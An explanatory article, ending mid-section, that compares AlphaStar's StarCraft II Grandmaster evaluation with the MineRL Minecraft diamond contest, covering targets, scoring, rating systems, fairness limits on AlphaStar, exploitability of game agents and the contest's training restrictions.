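# What Game Benchmarks Measure: AlphaStar's World-Class Play and the Minecraft Diamond

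## Benchmark targets, StarCraft II and Minecraft

AI researchers have used games as tests since the 1960s, when they focused mainly on chess programs. A game has rules and a way to tell who won, a computer can run it many thousands of times, and a popular game has strong human players to compare a program with. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Researchers later moved on to video games, where the player often sees only part of the world and has to act in real time.

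Two projects from 2019 set such a test in different ways. DeepMind built AlphaStar to play the war game StarCraft II as well as the best humans do. A group led from Carnegie Mellon University ran a contest to see whether a program could learn to obtain one diamond in Minecraft, a game of digging and building. The StarCraft project tested how well a system plays, while the Minecraft contest tested whether it can do one particular thing at all. Success in either case shows that the system met one target, which may not mean that it is capable in general. In *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, Volz and Naujoks (2020) call the famous wins over professional players very impressive, but find it hard to draw reliable conclusions from them about the algorithms' strengths and weaknesses.

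### StarCraft II

In the standard form of StarCraft II, two players start on the same map with a few workers each. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. To win, a player must gather minerals and gas, construct buildings that produce units, amass an army, and destroy all of the opponent's buildings, according to *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper in which Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues released the game as a research environment. A match lasts from a few minutes to an hour.

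These jobs compete for the same resources. Building a worker uses minerals now, but the worker gathers more over the following minutes, whereas a soldier is useful only if it fights. A player who builds only workers can lose to an early attack, and a player whose early attack fails has a poorer economy for the rest of the match. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units "micro", and they have to do both at once because the game runs in real time. Most people make between 30 and 300 actions a minute, and professionals often exceed 500 in bursts.

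Players also see only the ground near their own units. A "fog of war" hides the rest, so they must send a unit to find out what the opponent is building. At each step, a player has about 10<sup>26</sup> legal actions on average, according to *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement of its program.

### Minecraft and the route to a diamond

Minecraft does not require an opponent. The player sees, in first person, a landscape of blocks, which the game generates anew for each world. Players break blocks to get materials, which they combine into tools, shelters and whatever else they want. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019), in their paper on *MineRL*, a large collection of recorded human play, write that the game has "no single definable objective" and that players develop their own goals. They count 371 distinct items and estimate that one player would need several hundred hours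 to cover them all.

A diamond is one of those items. Mining it requires an iron pickaxe, getting the iron requires a stone pickaxe, and getting the stone requires a wooden one. The contest proposal by Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, breaks this route into twelve items. (NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences.) An agent, the program that acts in the game, earns points the first time it obtains each item.

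| Item | How a player gets it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Break a tree trunk | 1 |
| Planks | Craft from logs | 2 |
| Stick | Craft from planks | 4 |
| Crafting table | Craft from planks | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Combine planks and sticks at the table | 8 |
| Stone | Mine with the wooden pickaxe | 16 |
| Furnace | Craft from stone | 32 |
| Stone pickaxe | Combine stone and sticks | 32 |
| Iron ore | Mine with the stone pickaxe | 64 |
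| Iron ingot | Smelt the ore in the furnace | 128 |
| Iron pickaxe | Combine ingots and sticks | 256 |
| Diamond | Find one and mine it with the iron pickaxe | 1,024 |

An agent must complete every step to get a diamond, so small failure rates compound. If it completes each of the twelve steps 90% of the time, given that it completed the ones before, it gets a diamond in 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 28%, of its attempts. Real agents fail mostly at particular steps. In fifteen trials of *VistaWise* (2025), an agent that uses a language model to choose its actions, every run completed the first five of nine stages, 73% completed the next three, and 33% ended with a diamond.

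The last step is partly a search, since diamonds lie in a small portion of the world and iron is about twenty times as common. The contest's organisers thought it practically impossible for an agent to find a diamond by pressing buttons at random. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that experienced humans take about 20 minutes. The program it describes later obtained diamonds without any human examples.

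### Environment, task, score and target

A game benchmark has four parts that are easy to confuse. The environment is the simulated world plus the interface through which an agent sees and acts. The task is what the agent has to do there, including where it starts and how long it has. The score is a number that software computes from what happened. The *target* is the result that counts as success for the benchmark or research project.

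A single game can provide several tasks and several ways to score them. Along with the full game, Vinyals and colleagues released seven small StarCraft maps for practising parts of it. On one of them, the agent only has to walk a soldier to a beacon repeatedly. They gave the full game two scores. The first is the result at the end, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The second is the Blizzard score, named after the game's maker, which is a running total of a player's resources, research, units and buildings. The running total gives a learning agent feedback at every step, but it tracks winning only partly, since a player can pile up minerals and still lose. The researchers wrote that the win-or-loss result was the one they cared about. Beating the game's weaker built-in opponents is little evidence of skill, and their stated long-term objective was to defeat top human players.

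In the Minecraft contest, an agent can earn over a third of the points without finding a diamond, which was the contest's goal. The table's points total 1,571, and an agent that makes the iron pickaxe but never finds a diamond collects 547 of them.

The time limit matters too. Under the contest proposal, an attempt ended when the agent died, obtained a diamond or used up 15 minutes, while Hafner and colleagues allowed 30. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, so these are rather different tests, though people call both the diamond task.

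The two main kinds of target are milestones and levels. A *milestone* is something a system either achieves or does not, such as obtaining one diamond or finishing a game. A *level* is a system's position on a scale of skill. StarCraft II measures level with a Match Making Rating (MMR), which rises when a player wins and falls when the player loses. MMR is a relative measure because it depends on who else is playing, while obtaining a diamond is an absolute one. Volz and Naujoks recommend that anyone reporting a result state whether the measure is absolute or relative, and whether it records degrees of success or only a win or loss.

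A *threshold*, the point on a performance scale at which a result counts as a pass, connects the two forms. Blizzard's online service sorts players by rating into seven leagues, from Bronze up to Grandmaster. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar reached the top league. Reaching Grandmaster is a milestone on a rating scale, so a reader can also check how far AlphaStar's rating exceeded the threshold. Getting a single diamond has no such scale. Researchers can create one by running many attempts and reporting the success rate, the share in which the agent gets its diamond. Someone then has to decide whether a given rate, such as one in a thousand, is enough to pass.

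Volz and Naujoks use "milestone" more loosely. They apply the term "milestone challenge" to any single, narrowly defined problem that pushes research forward, and they discuss AlphaStar's matches as one. Under the narrower definition, AlphaStar reached a level on a scale, and the milestone is a point that someone chose to mark on that scale.

### Two senses of "open-ended"

People often describe both games as open-ended, and they mean different things by it.

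StarCraft II is an open-ended task in that players can keep improving without reaching a fixed end state, and the rating has no maximum. Game theory implies a limit in principle, an equilibrium strategy that no opponent could exploit, but nobody knows what it is for StarCraft II. The game's world, however, is quite closed, with two sides and one way to win.

Minecraft, by contrast, is an open-ended world in which a designer can set a goal as closed as they like. The diamond task in Guss and colleagues' collection gives a reward of +1 for obtaining a diamond and then ends. An agent that can already do this can improve only by doing it more often or more quickly. The game's several hundred hours' worth of other items don't count toward the task. The same collection includes Survival, the game's ordinary mode, which has no set goal. The researchers rewarded players for how well they did on the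 other tasks, but in Survival they rewarded only time spent playing, to avoid imposing an artificial goal.

Researchers who study open-endedness itself have not agreed on a definition either. Sigaud, Baldassarre and Colas (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, found no consensus and proposed that, at minimum, an open-ended process must keep producing, over an infinite horizon, things that an observer considers new. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes and colleagues added that the observer must be able to learn from what came before. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could satisfy both conditions without ever getting better at anything.

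Their alternative concerns how much an agent needs to know in order to do well. They work with bandits, very simple environments in which an agent repeatedly picks an action *A* and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts θ. For any level of expected reward ρ they define a "bit-equivalent":

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A)$$

Here $\bar r_\theta(A)$ is the average reward for the action, and $I(\theta; A)$ measures how much information about θ the choice of action carries. So $B_\rho$ is the least information an agent must have about its environment to earn ρ. The environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the time so far, grows in proportion to that time. An environment with only *n* actions cannot be open-ended, because choosing among them never takes more than log *n* of information. But an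 environment can be open-ended even if every reward is 0 or 1.

That last result is the useful one for interpreting game benchmarks. A task is not closed just because each attempt has a yes-or-no outcome. This fits StarCraft II, where every match ends in a win, a loss or occasionally a tie, and skill can still grow. The proofs cover only bandits, so applying the result to real games is an analogy.

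In work on language models, *open-ended* often has another meaning. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) uses it for tasks, such as free writing, where success is ambiguous and no single criterion can settle it. Neither game target is open-ended in this sense, because software can check who won a match and whether there is a diamond in the inventory.

### How the agents learn

Both projects relied on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A reward may arrive thousands of actions after the decision that led to it, which makes it hard for the agent to learn which decision that was.

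In imitation learning, an agent trains on records of people playing. It learns to predict what the human did next in each situation, then takes that action itself. Blizzard released anonymised replays of StarCraft II matches for this purpose, and Guss and colleagues recorded over 60 million pairs of situation and action in Minecraft. Copying people gets an agent to sensible behaviour quickly but doesn't specifically train it to play better than they do, so researchers often follow it with reinforcement learning.

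In self-play, an agent practises against versions of itself. DeepMind's October 2019 post on the StarCraft project, also titled *AlphaStar*, recounts how IBM researchers combined self-play with reinforcement learning in 1992 to train TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves along with the learner, but a known weakness is that training can go in circles. An agent that favours rock is replaced by one that plays paper, then by one that plays scissors, then by one that plays rock again. Each version beats the last, yet there is no overall improvement. StarCraft strategies beat one another in much the same circular way. DeepMind calls the combination of learning and self-play "open-ended learning", where "open-ended" describes the training rather than the goal.

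Self-play cannot be used on the diamond task because there is no opponent. A beginner faces the same twelve items as an expert. The organisers made up for this by providing recordings of human play and awarding points for items collected along the way.

### Why compare these two

AlphaStar and the diamond contest both date from 2019 and involved largely the same circle of people. DeepMind announced AlphaStar in January and its Grandmaster result in October, and the contest concluded at NeurIPS in December. Oriol Vinyals, first author of the main AlphaStar paper, advised the contest and later co-authored the report on it, *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020).

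Milani and colleagues open that report with AlphaStar, listing it first among the field's "celebrated successes". They then complain that such systems need ever more computing power and practice, so fewer and fewer researchers can reproduce them, let alone improve on them. The contest was meant to encourage methods that needed less of both. The organisers retrained each finalist's program from scratch, for six days, on at most 8 million frames of Minecraft, or roughly 110 hours of play. In their proposal, Guss and colleagues had cited DeepMind's figure of up to 200 years of StarCraft II play for each agent in AlphaStar's January version, about 16,000 times as much.

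The two projects can reasonably be compared, but not as a controlled experiment, because they differ in the kind of target, the budget, the number of players and what the agent can see. AlphaStar had beaten two professionals by January 2019, and in December no contest team had a diamond. These results don't show that a diamond is harder to get than a win over a professional, because AlphaStar had centuries of practice and the contest agents had less than five days.

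## AlphaStar and the aim of world-class play

DeepMind stated AlphaStar's aim differently in January and October 2019. In January, it introduced the program as "the first Artificial Intelligence to defeat a top professional player", a claim about beating a particular person. In October, it described what it had attempted since then as "playing the full game at a Grandmaster level under professionally approved conditions", which refers to a level on a rating scale and rules about how the program may play.

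The October aim is harder in most ways. It covers all three races instead of one, several maps instead of one, and whichever opponents the matchmaking system assigns. It is easier in one way, because the Grandmaster league also includes players well below the best professionals.

### Training, in order

The October agents began by imitating people. Vinyals and colleagues trained one neural network per race on 971,000 replays by players in roughly the top 22%, then tuned the networks on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. They also gave the network a summary of the player's strategy from each replay, such as the first 20 units and buildings, as an extra input. This helped a single network retain many different openings.

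The researchers then trained the agents with reinforcement learning, using the match result as the main reward. Learning from results alone makes new strategies hard to discover. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units benefits from switching to air units only if it carries out a long and precise sequence of steps, and a clumsy attempt loses more games than not trying. Random variation will almost never produce the whole sequence. The researchers therefore kept the agents close to human play. They sometimes gave an agent a bonus for following a strategy taken from a replay, and they penalized it whenever its choices diverged from those of the imitation network.

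In smaller experiments on one map and one matchup, an agent trained with all of the human data reached an internal rating of 1,540. An agent trained with none of it reached 149, below the 418 of the game's own "Very Easy" opponent. A bot that never acts is rated 0.

The last stage was the league, a population of agents that trained against one another. Twelve agents learned in parallel for 44 days. The league periodically saved a frozen copy of each agent as an opponent for the others, and by the end it had created almost 900 players.

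| Agent type | Number | Opponents during training | Restarts from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | 35% current main agents, 50% past players of all kinds, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and old main exploiters | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Current main agents, or their older copies while the current ones are too strong | Every time it adds a copy to the league |
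| League exploiter | 6, two per race | Past players of all kinds | A quarter of the times it adds a copy |

When a main agent plays past opponents, it mostly meets the ones that give it trouble. If *A* is the learning agent, the chance that its next opponent is the frozen player *B* is

$$P(B) = \frac{(1 - \mathbb{P}[A \text{ beats } B])^p}{\sum_{C} (1 - \mathbb{P}[A \text{ beats } C])^p}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates and *p* sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Take *p* = 1 and three candidates that *A* beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. *A* will then play them in 7%, 36% and 57% of its games. It never plays an opponent that it always beats.

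### Why beating all comers takes exploiters

Because StarCraft strategies beat one another in cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), an agent that practises only against its latest self can forget how to beat an older one. A known remedy, fictitious self-play, has the agent practise against all its past versions equally. DeepMind tried this and found it wasn't enough to produce strong agents.

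If one past player in 500 uses a trick that beats the agent every time, the agent loses only 0.2% of its practice games to the trick, so it has little to gain by learning the defence. But a human opponent who knows the trick can use it in every game. Choosing hard opponents more often fixes that part of the problem, but only for tricks that some player in the league already uses. An agent trying to beat everybody has no reason to develop a narrow trick that works against one rival and loses to the rest.

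A main exploiter is trained only to beat the current main agents, and it can be a poor player otherwise. When it finds a weakness, a frozen copy of it joins the league, and the main agents keep playing against it until they learn to counter it. League exploiters do the same for weaknesses that the whole population shares. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, the professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who advised DeepMind, showed a match in which AlphaStar plugged a gap in a wall of buildings with a single unit. Vinyals credited reinforcement learning in general but "especially" the exploiters, since an exploiter would probably have sneaked through the gap.

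The smaller experiments support this account. Main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised that to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The experiments also show that two agents can have nearly equal ratings even though one is much more vulnerable to certain opponents. Plain self-play reached 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 for self-play mixed with games against past players. But its win rate against whichever past version it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture.

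Vinyals and colleagues also searched the finished league for circles, meaning groups of three players in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, each at least 70% of the time. They found about 3,000,000 circles that involved an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and they improved against 17 strategies that the researchers had kept out of the league. This is good evidence that the main agents became harder to exploit, though only by opponents that DeepMind's own software could produce.

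### The matches with TLO and MaNa

The January version came from an earlier league, which ran for 14 days and trained only Protoss agents to play other Protoss on a single map. In DeepMind's private tests, it beat TLO 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 a week later.

The win over TLO is weak evidence of professional strength, because he played Protoss rather than his usual Zerg. DeepMind described him as a Grandmaster-level Protoss player, but Synced (2019) reported that he told a commentator his Protoss was "not pro level". He had practised about a hundred games with the race. The win over MaNa is stronger evidence, because he normally plays Protoss and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

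DeepMind drew a new agent from the league for each game, so neither man played the same opponent twice. MaNa therefore had little chance to find a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next, and his 5–0 loss was the combined result of five different agents.

On 24 January 2019, when DeepMind revealed these results, MaNa played one more game live and won. In *Have Hope, Humanity*, Newcomb (2019) gives the overall score as ten wins for AlphaStar and one for the humans, but the eleventh game was against a new prototype that had to move a camera around the map and had trained for only seven days. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) suggests that the camera, the short training, or flaws that any skilled player could have found might explain the loss. He leans towards the first two. The prototype had trained only as long as the agents that beat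 TLO, which lost 94% of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa. However, MaNa won by harassing the prototype in a way that it handled badly, which may point to the third explanation, and one game is not enough to tell the three apart.

### Was it a fair fight?

Critics of the ten wins objected to AlphaStar's speed, its precision and its view of the map. On speed, DeepMind replied that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, DeepMind weakened that argument by clarifying that TLO's total was high because of rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

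Korzekwa measured those bursts as five-second peaks in AlphaStar's games against MaNa and in 15 other professional games. Professionals often peaked at 550 to 600 actions a minute outside combat, when many of the actions were repeated presses of one key. In combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and he was not confident that any of them exceeded 450. AlphaStar's peaks came in combat, where each action was different and exactly placed. It reached nearly 500 or more in each of its five wins over MaNa.

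Korzekwa concluded that this advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the result, but warned that useful and useless actions are hard to tell apart in a replay. His comparison is more informative than DeepMind's averages because a battle lasting a few seconds can decide a match.

The effect of AlphaStar's view of the map is harder to assess. In the ten wins, AlphaStar received data on every visible unit at once, while MaNa and TLO had to move their screens around to look. The fog of war still hid the same areas from both sides. DeepMind replied that a version with a camera had become almost as strong, with a rating above 7,000 on its internal scale. DeepMind estimated that rating from games between programs, and the camera version lost its only public game.

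DeepMind then changed the rules for its agents. The October version could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. That is 264 actions a minute by DeepMind's count, but up to 792 by the game's, which can count one of these actions as up to three. In the October games, the agents averaged between 200 and 259 actions a minute, depending on the race, and the humans between 234 and 317. The agents' peaks were also lower than the humans'. The agents saw full details only of what was in camera view. They waited an average of 370 milliseconds between observations of the game, and their reactions were delayed by about another 110 milliseconds.

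The caps seem to have improved the play. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that the earlier style had been "a little bit degenerate", often relying on one type of unit and one perfectly executed attack, and that strategies became more varied soon after the caps came in. When Vinyals and colleagues tried different caps, agents with a lower cap were weaker, as one would expect, but so were agents with a higher one. They guess that the faster agents spent their training polishing unit control instead of learning new strategies.

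Some differences remained:

- AlphaStar still read the game as data. It received facts that a person has to infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy unit.
- It could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, which people can do less flexibly.
- Outside the camera view it could aim more accurately than a person can, though inside the view it was less accurate. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar could not act outside its view at all, but the published paper applies that rule only to certain actions, such as placing buildings.

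The researchers wrote that the agents did not appear to exploit these extra abilities. They cited TLO, who found the new version "very fair" and no longer superhuman in its control. TLO knows the game far better than most critics, but he was also on the team and a co-author of the paper. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that players who watched replays of AlphaStar's online games, with the new limits in force, still noticed actions that would be extremely hard or impossible for a person.

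Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) argue in *Leveling the Playing Field* that a completely fair contest between a person and a program would need a program essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. They list seven ways in which such a match can be unequal: what each side perceives, how it can act, its experience, the knowledge it starts from, its computing power, its psychology and its common sense. DeepMind's limits on AlphaStar dealt with the first two. AlphaStar still had far more practice than any human and could not get tired or nervous, while its opponents had a lifetime of general knowledge.

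They also cite Haomiao Huang, who argued that it is good for a research program to find a strategy that makes the most of its advantages, because the techniques are meant for real problems. His argument is reasonable if the question is whether the training works, but it doesn't support DeepMind's claim in January that AlphaStar out-thought its opponents.

### How a rating turns wins into a level

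A single game gives one bit of information, a win or a loss. A rating system combines many such results by assuming that each player has a hidden strength and that the difference in strength between two players determines how often each one wins. The best-known system is the one that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Under it, the expected score of player *A* against player *B* is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

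where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings, and a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If *A* has 1,800 points and *B* has 1,600, then $E_A = 1/(1 + 10^{-0.5})$, or about 0.76. *A* should score 76 points in 100 games.

After each game, the system changes a player's rating by a fixed factor times the actual score minus the expected score. With a factor of 32, *A* gains about 8 points by beating *B* and loses about 24 by losing. The rating settles where gains and losses balance. *A* doesn't need to have played everyone else, since beating a player of known strength also helps predict how *A* would do against the others.

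Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, works on the same principle with a different curve. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the chance that a player rated *r* beats one rated $r_i$ is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r - r_i}{568}\right)$$

when the system is about as sure of both ratings as it ever gets. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as the gap grows. A lead of 200 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and it takes a lead of 400 to reach 76%. So 400 points of MMR correspond to about 200 points of Elo, and a reader who knows chess ratings will overestimate the gaps in StarCraft unless they halve them.

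The curve can also be used to estimate a player's rating from match results. If a player wins 20 of 30 games against opponents rated 6,000, the rating that makes those results most likely is about 6,245. DeepMind computed its final ratings this way. It checked the method on TLO's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, compared with Battle.net's average of 6,336 for him.

MMR can therefore be read, much like Elo, as a forecast of how often a player will win. Both are relative measures, and both reduce skill to a single number, which cannot represent a cycle of wins. If *A* beats *B*, *B* beats *C* and *C* beats *A*, each 70% of the time, all three have the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts 50% for every game. This was not a large problem on average on Battle.net, where the win rates of AlphaStar and of human players above 6,000 MMR both followed the predicted curve closely.

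### The Battle.net evaluation

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net's European server in the summer of 2019. Players could opt in to the experiment, and most did, but they did not know which of their opponents was AlphaStar. It used anonymous accounts, as many people do, and had no information about who its opponents were. The matchmaking system chose its opponents and picked each map from four of the seven then in use. Blizzard had changed the selection a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used only the four maps kept from the previous selection instead of retraining AlphaStar.

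The test covered three snapshots of the agents, taken before, during and after league training.

| Snapshot | Games per race | Rating | Standing among ranked players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (imitation only) | 30 | 3,699 on average | Above 84% |
| Mid (27 days of league training) | 60 | Still rising when testing stopped | Top 0.5% |
| Final (44 days) | 30 more, starting from Mid's rating | 6,275 Protoss, 6,048 Terran, 5,835 Zerg | Above 99.8% |

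The supervised agent in the first row, which learned only by copying people, ranked above 84% of ranked players, though most of the replays it copied came from players better than it. League training then added more than 2,000 rating points for every race. On Battle.net's curve, the final agents would almost never lose to the supervised ones.

After 50 games of the midpoint test, players noticed three accounts that had each played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, Scientific American reported. The accounts were AlphaStar's. DeepMind stopped the test early and switched between several accounts for the final test. An opponent who recognises a program can play against its known habits, which makes the game a different test from an ordinary one.

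Scientific American counted 61 wins in 90 games against high-ranking players, the same number of games the final agents played. Ninety games are enough to place AlphaStar near the top of the scale, but not to determine its exact rating. By Battle.net's formula, each agent's 30 games leave a standard error of roughly 130 points. The 440-point gap between the Protoss and Zerg agents is probably real, but the 227-point gap between Protoss and Terran could easily be luck.

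Even so, this design provides much more information than games against a few invited opponents can. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later program that also trained in a league, played against four players of Master or Grandmaster rank and lost one match to a Grandmaster. Those games show roughly which players the program is comparable to, but they do not put it at a particular point on the scale.

### Grandmaster, professional, champion, superhuman

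People have described AlphaStar with all four of these words, and they set very different standards.

*Grandmaster* is the best-supported term. Blizzard reserves the league for the top 200 players in each region, as Korzekwa notes. In Europe, which has about 90,000 ranked players, that is the top 0.22%. The cut-off is based on rank, so if everyone improved equally, a player would need to be better than before to qualify. All three final agents met the cut-off. The term is less precise than the ratings, since it covers both the Zerg agent's 5,835 and the Protoss agent's 6,275.

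The claim of *professional* strength is also well supported, at least for Protoss. AlphaStar had beaten MaNa under looser conditions, and under the stricter ones its Protoss rating came close to that of TLO, a working professional who is not at the top of the profession. DeepMind calculated a rating of 6,334 for TLO, and the rating formula predicts that he would win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent, 69% against the Terran agent and 81% against the Zerg agent.

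AlphaStar's wins over professionals took place in private test matches, and the 99.8% figure came from a different version of the program playing online under tighter limits. The two results are easy to confuse. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) credits AlphaStar with beating professionals "in *StarCraft II* tournaments" and then gives the 99.8% figure.

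There is little evidence that AlphaStar played at the level of a *champion*. According to the newsletter item *Take That, Humans!*, DeepMind let visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's annual convention, play AlphaStar in November 2019. Joona "Serral" Sotala, who in 2018 had become the first player from outside Korea to win the game's world championship series, played it there. Spectators reported that AlphaStar won four of their five games. If the two were evenly matched, AlphaStar would win at least four of five games about 19% of the time. Spectators also reported that Serral had no warm-up and was not using his own equipment, and that another strong player beat AlphaStar in seven of ten games at the same event. The games suggest that AlphaStar could challenge a champion, but they were too few and too informal to show that it was as good as one.

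Chess and Go programs are superhuman in the sense that they are stronger than every human. AlphaStar did not show that it was. At the time, Scientific American quoted Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, who called its play "essentially" superhuman, and Dave Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland, who said that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". The magazine also reported that AlphaStar couldn't beat the world's best player. Judging by the ratings, Churchill was closer to right, though "not yet even close" looks too strong after Serral's games.

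DeepMind nevertheless considered its benchmark met and declared the StarCraft II challenge complete. It was right by the aim it stated in October. However, the long-term objective in 2017 had been to defeat top human players, and the result, though good, does not fully meet that objective.

### A high rating and worst-case strength

Churchill also criticized AlphaStar for remaining vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. Korzekwa described games posted by people who believed they had played AlphaStar online. In some, the program put up buildings that trapped it in its base, or kept to a plan that was plainly failing. MaNa said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

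A rating can stay high despite such weaknesses because it averages over the opponents a player happens to meet. Suppose an agent wins 70% of its games against each of 99 opponents and loses every game against a hundredth. If it plays them all equally often, its overall win rate is still 69.3% and its rating is hardly affected, but anyone who can copy the hundredth opponent's play will beat it every time.

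The Battle.net test was not designed to find such an opponent. Players met AlphaStar by chance and without knowing it, so few could study it and come back with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues chose these conditions to estimate AlphaStar's strength against a stable field of opponents, and they acknowledge that the conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

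OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team game Dota 2, did face repeated play. In April 2019 OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of its competitive games. But Canaan and colleagues report that one team beat it ten times in a row. If every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, a run of ten wins would essentially never happen, so that team had found an approach that worked.

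A more systematic example comes from Go, where the top programs are clearly stronger than humans. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, much as a main exploiter trains against a main agent. The attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

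In follow-up work, members of the same group tested three defences: training the program on hand-made examples of the trap, alternating many rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these protected the program against known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three.

AlphaStar may be better protected than KataGo was, since its training included exploiters from the start. But repeated rounds of attack and retraining, the Go defence most like a league, also failed against a new attacker. The Battle.net experiment did not measure how exploitable AlphaStar is. Researchers could measure this by freezing one agent, letting strong players and purpose-trained programs play it as often as they like, and recording how its win rate changes as they learn.

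## Obtaining a diamond in Minecraft as a yes-or-no goal

Whether an agent obtains a diamond depends on how it learned, which controls it has and how long it may play. Several research groups have built agents that obtain diamonds, but these conditions differed so much that ranking the agents by success rate would be misleading.

### The goal and the score

The MineRL diamond contests ran each year from 2019 to 2021. The agent started at a random place with an empty inventory. It saw a 64-by-64-pixel image from the player's viewpoint and a count of the relevant items it was carrying. It acted 20 times a second, so it had 18,000 steps in the 15-minute limit. It moved, turned and dug much as a player does, but it could craft an item with a single action instead of using the game's menus.

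The organisers wanted agents to obtain a diamond, but they ranked teams by their average points over many attempts. An agent earns 19 points if it stops after the wooden pickaxe, 67 if it gets as far as the furnace, 99 if it also makes the stone pickaxe, 547 if it reaches the iron pickaxe, and 1,571 if it completes the whole route to the diamond.

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021), the proposal for the second contest, explains that the organisers rewarded the earlier items because the full task was so difficult. If they had counted only diamonds, every team in the first two contests would have tied on zero. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) adds that the steeply rising values were meant to favour agents that get closer to a diamond over those that reliably collect the early items.

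An agent that never finds a diamond can still score higher than one that sometimes does, so a points total is a poor substitute for the number of diamonds. As an extreme case, suppose one agent makes an iron pickaxe in every attempt but never finds a diamond, while another finds a diamond in 30% of its attempts and collects nothing in the rest. The first averages 547 points and the second 471. The second would need a diamond in about 35% of its attempts to match the first.

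### Limits on learning in 2019

The organisers also cared about how an agent learned to play. According to Milani and colleagues, the winners of earlier reinforcement learning contests had often relied on hand-engineered features and large amounts of computing. This is why the organisers retrained the finalists' programs themselves in 2019, under strict limits:

- To make sure that each agent really started from scratch, the organisers deleted any file larger than 4 megabytes in case it contained a trained network.
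- The budget of 8 million frames allowed about 444 practice attempts of full length.
- The organisers covered the game's blocks with textures that no team had seen, and they altered the actions too. A program tuned to the usual look of a tree lost that advantage.
- Teams could not write rules that depended on the agent's situation, such as switching to a different behaviour after it had collected a certain number of logs.

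Most of the leading programs used the recordings of human play. The winning team, CDS, obtained no diamond and averaged 61.61 points, slightly less than an agent would earn by getting as far as the furnace every time. Its agent made an iron pickaxe, the last item before the diamond, in at least one of its 100 attempts.

The second-place team, mc_rl, scored 42.41 by learning only from human recordings. The ninth-place team, karolisram, learned only through practice in the game, using reinforcement learning, and scored 7.87, about what an agent gets for a log, some planks and a stick. The gap suggests that human examples helped more than practice when practice was this limited, though comparing two teams is not a controlled experiment.

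All nine leading teams had also simplified the list of actions, for example by removing ones that experts almost never used. For 2020, Guss and colleagues made such tailoring harder by encoding the actions and the inventory as strings of numbers with no readable meaning, so a team could no longer tell which action crafted a pickaxe. The best valid score that year was 39.55, and again nobody obtained a diamond.

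### The first diamonds in the contest

In 2021 the organisers split the contest into two tracks. The research track kept the restrictions, including limits of 8 million frames of practice and four days of training on a single graphics processor (GPU). The introductory track set the same task but allowed readable actions, hand-written behaviour and any amount of training.

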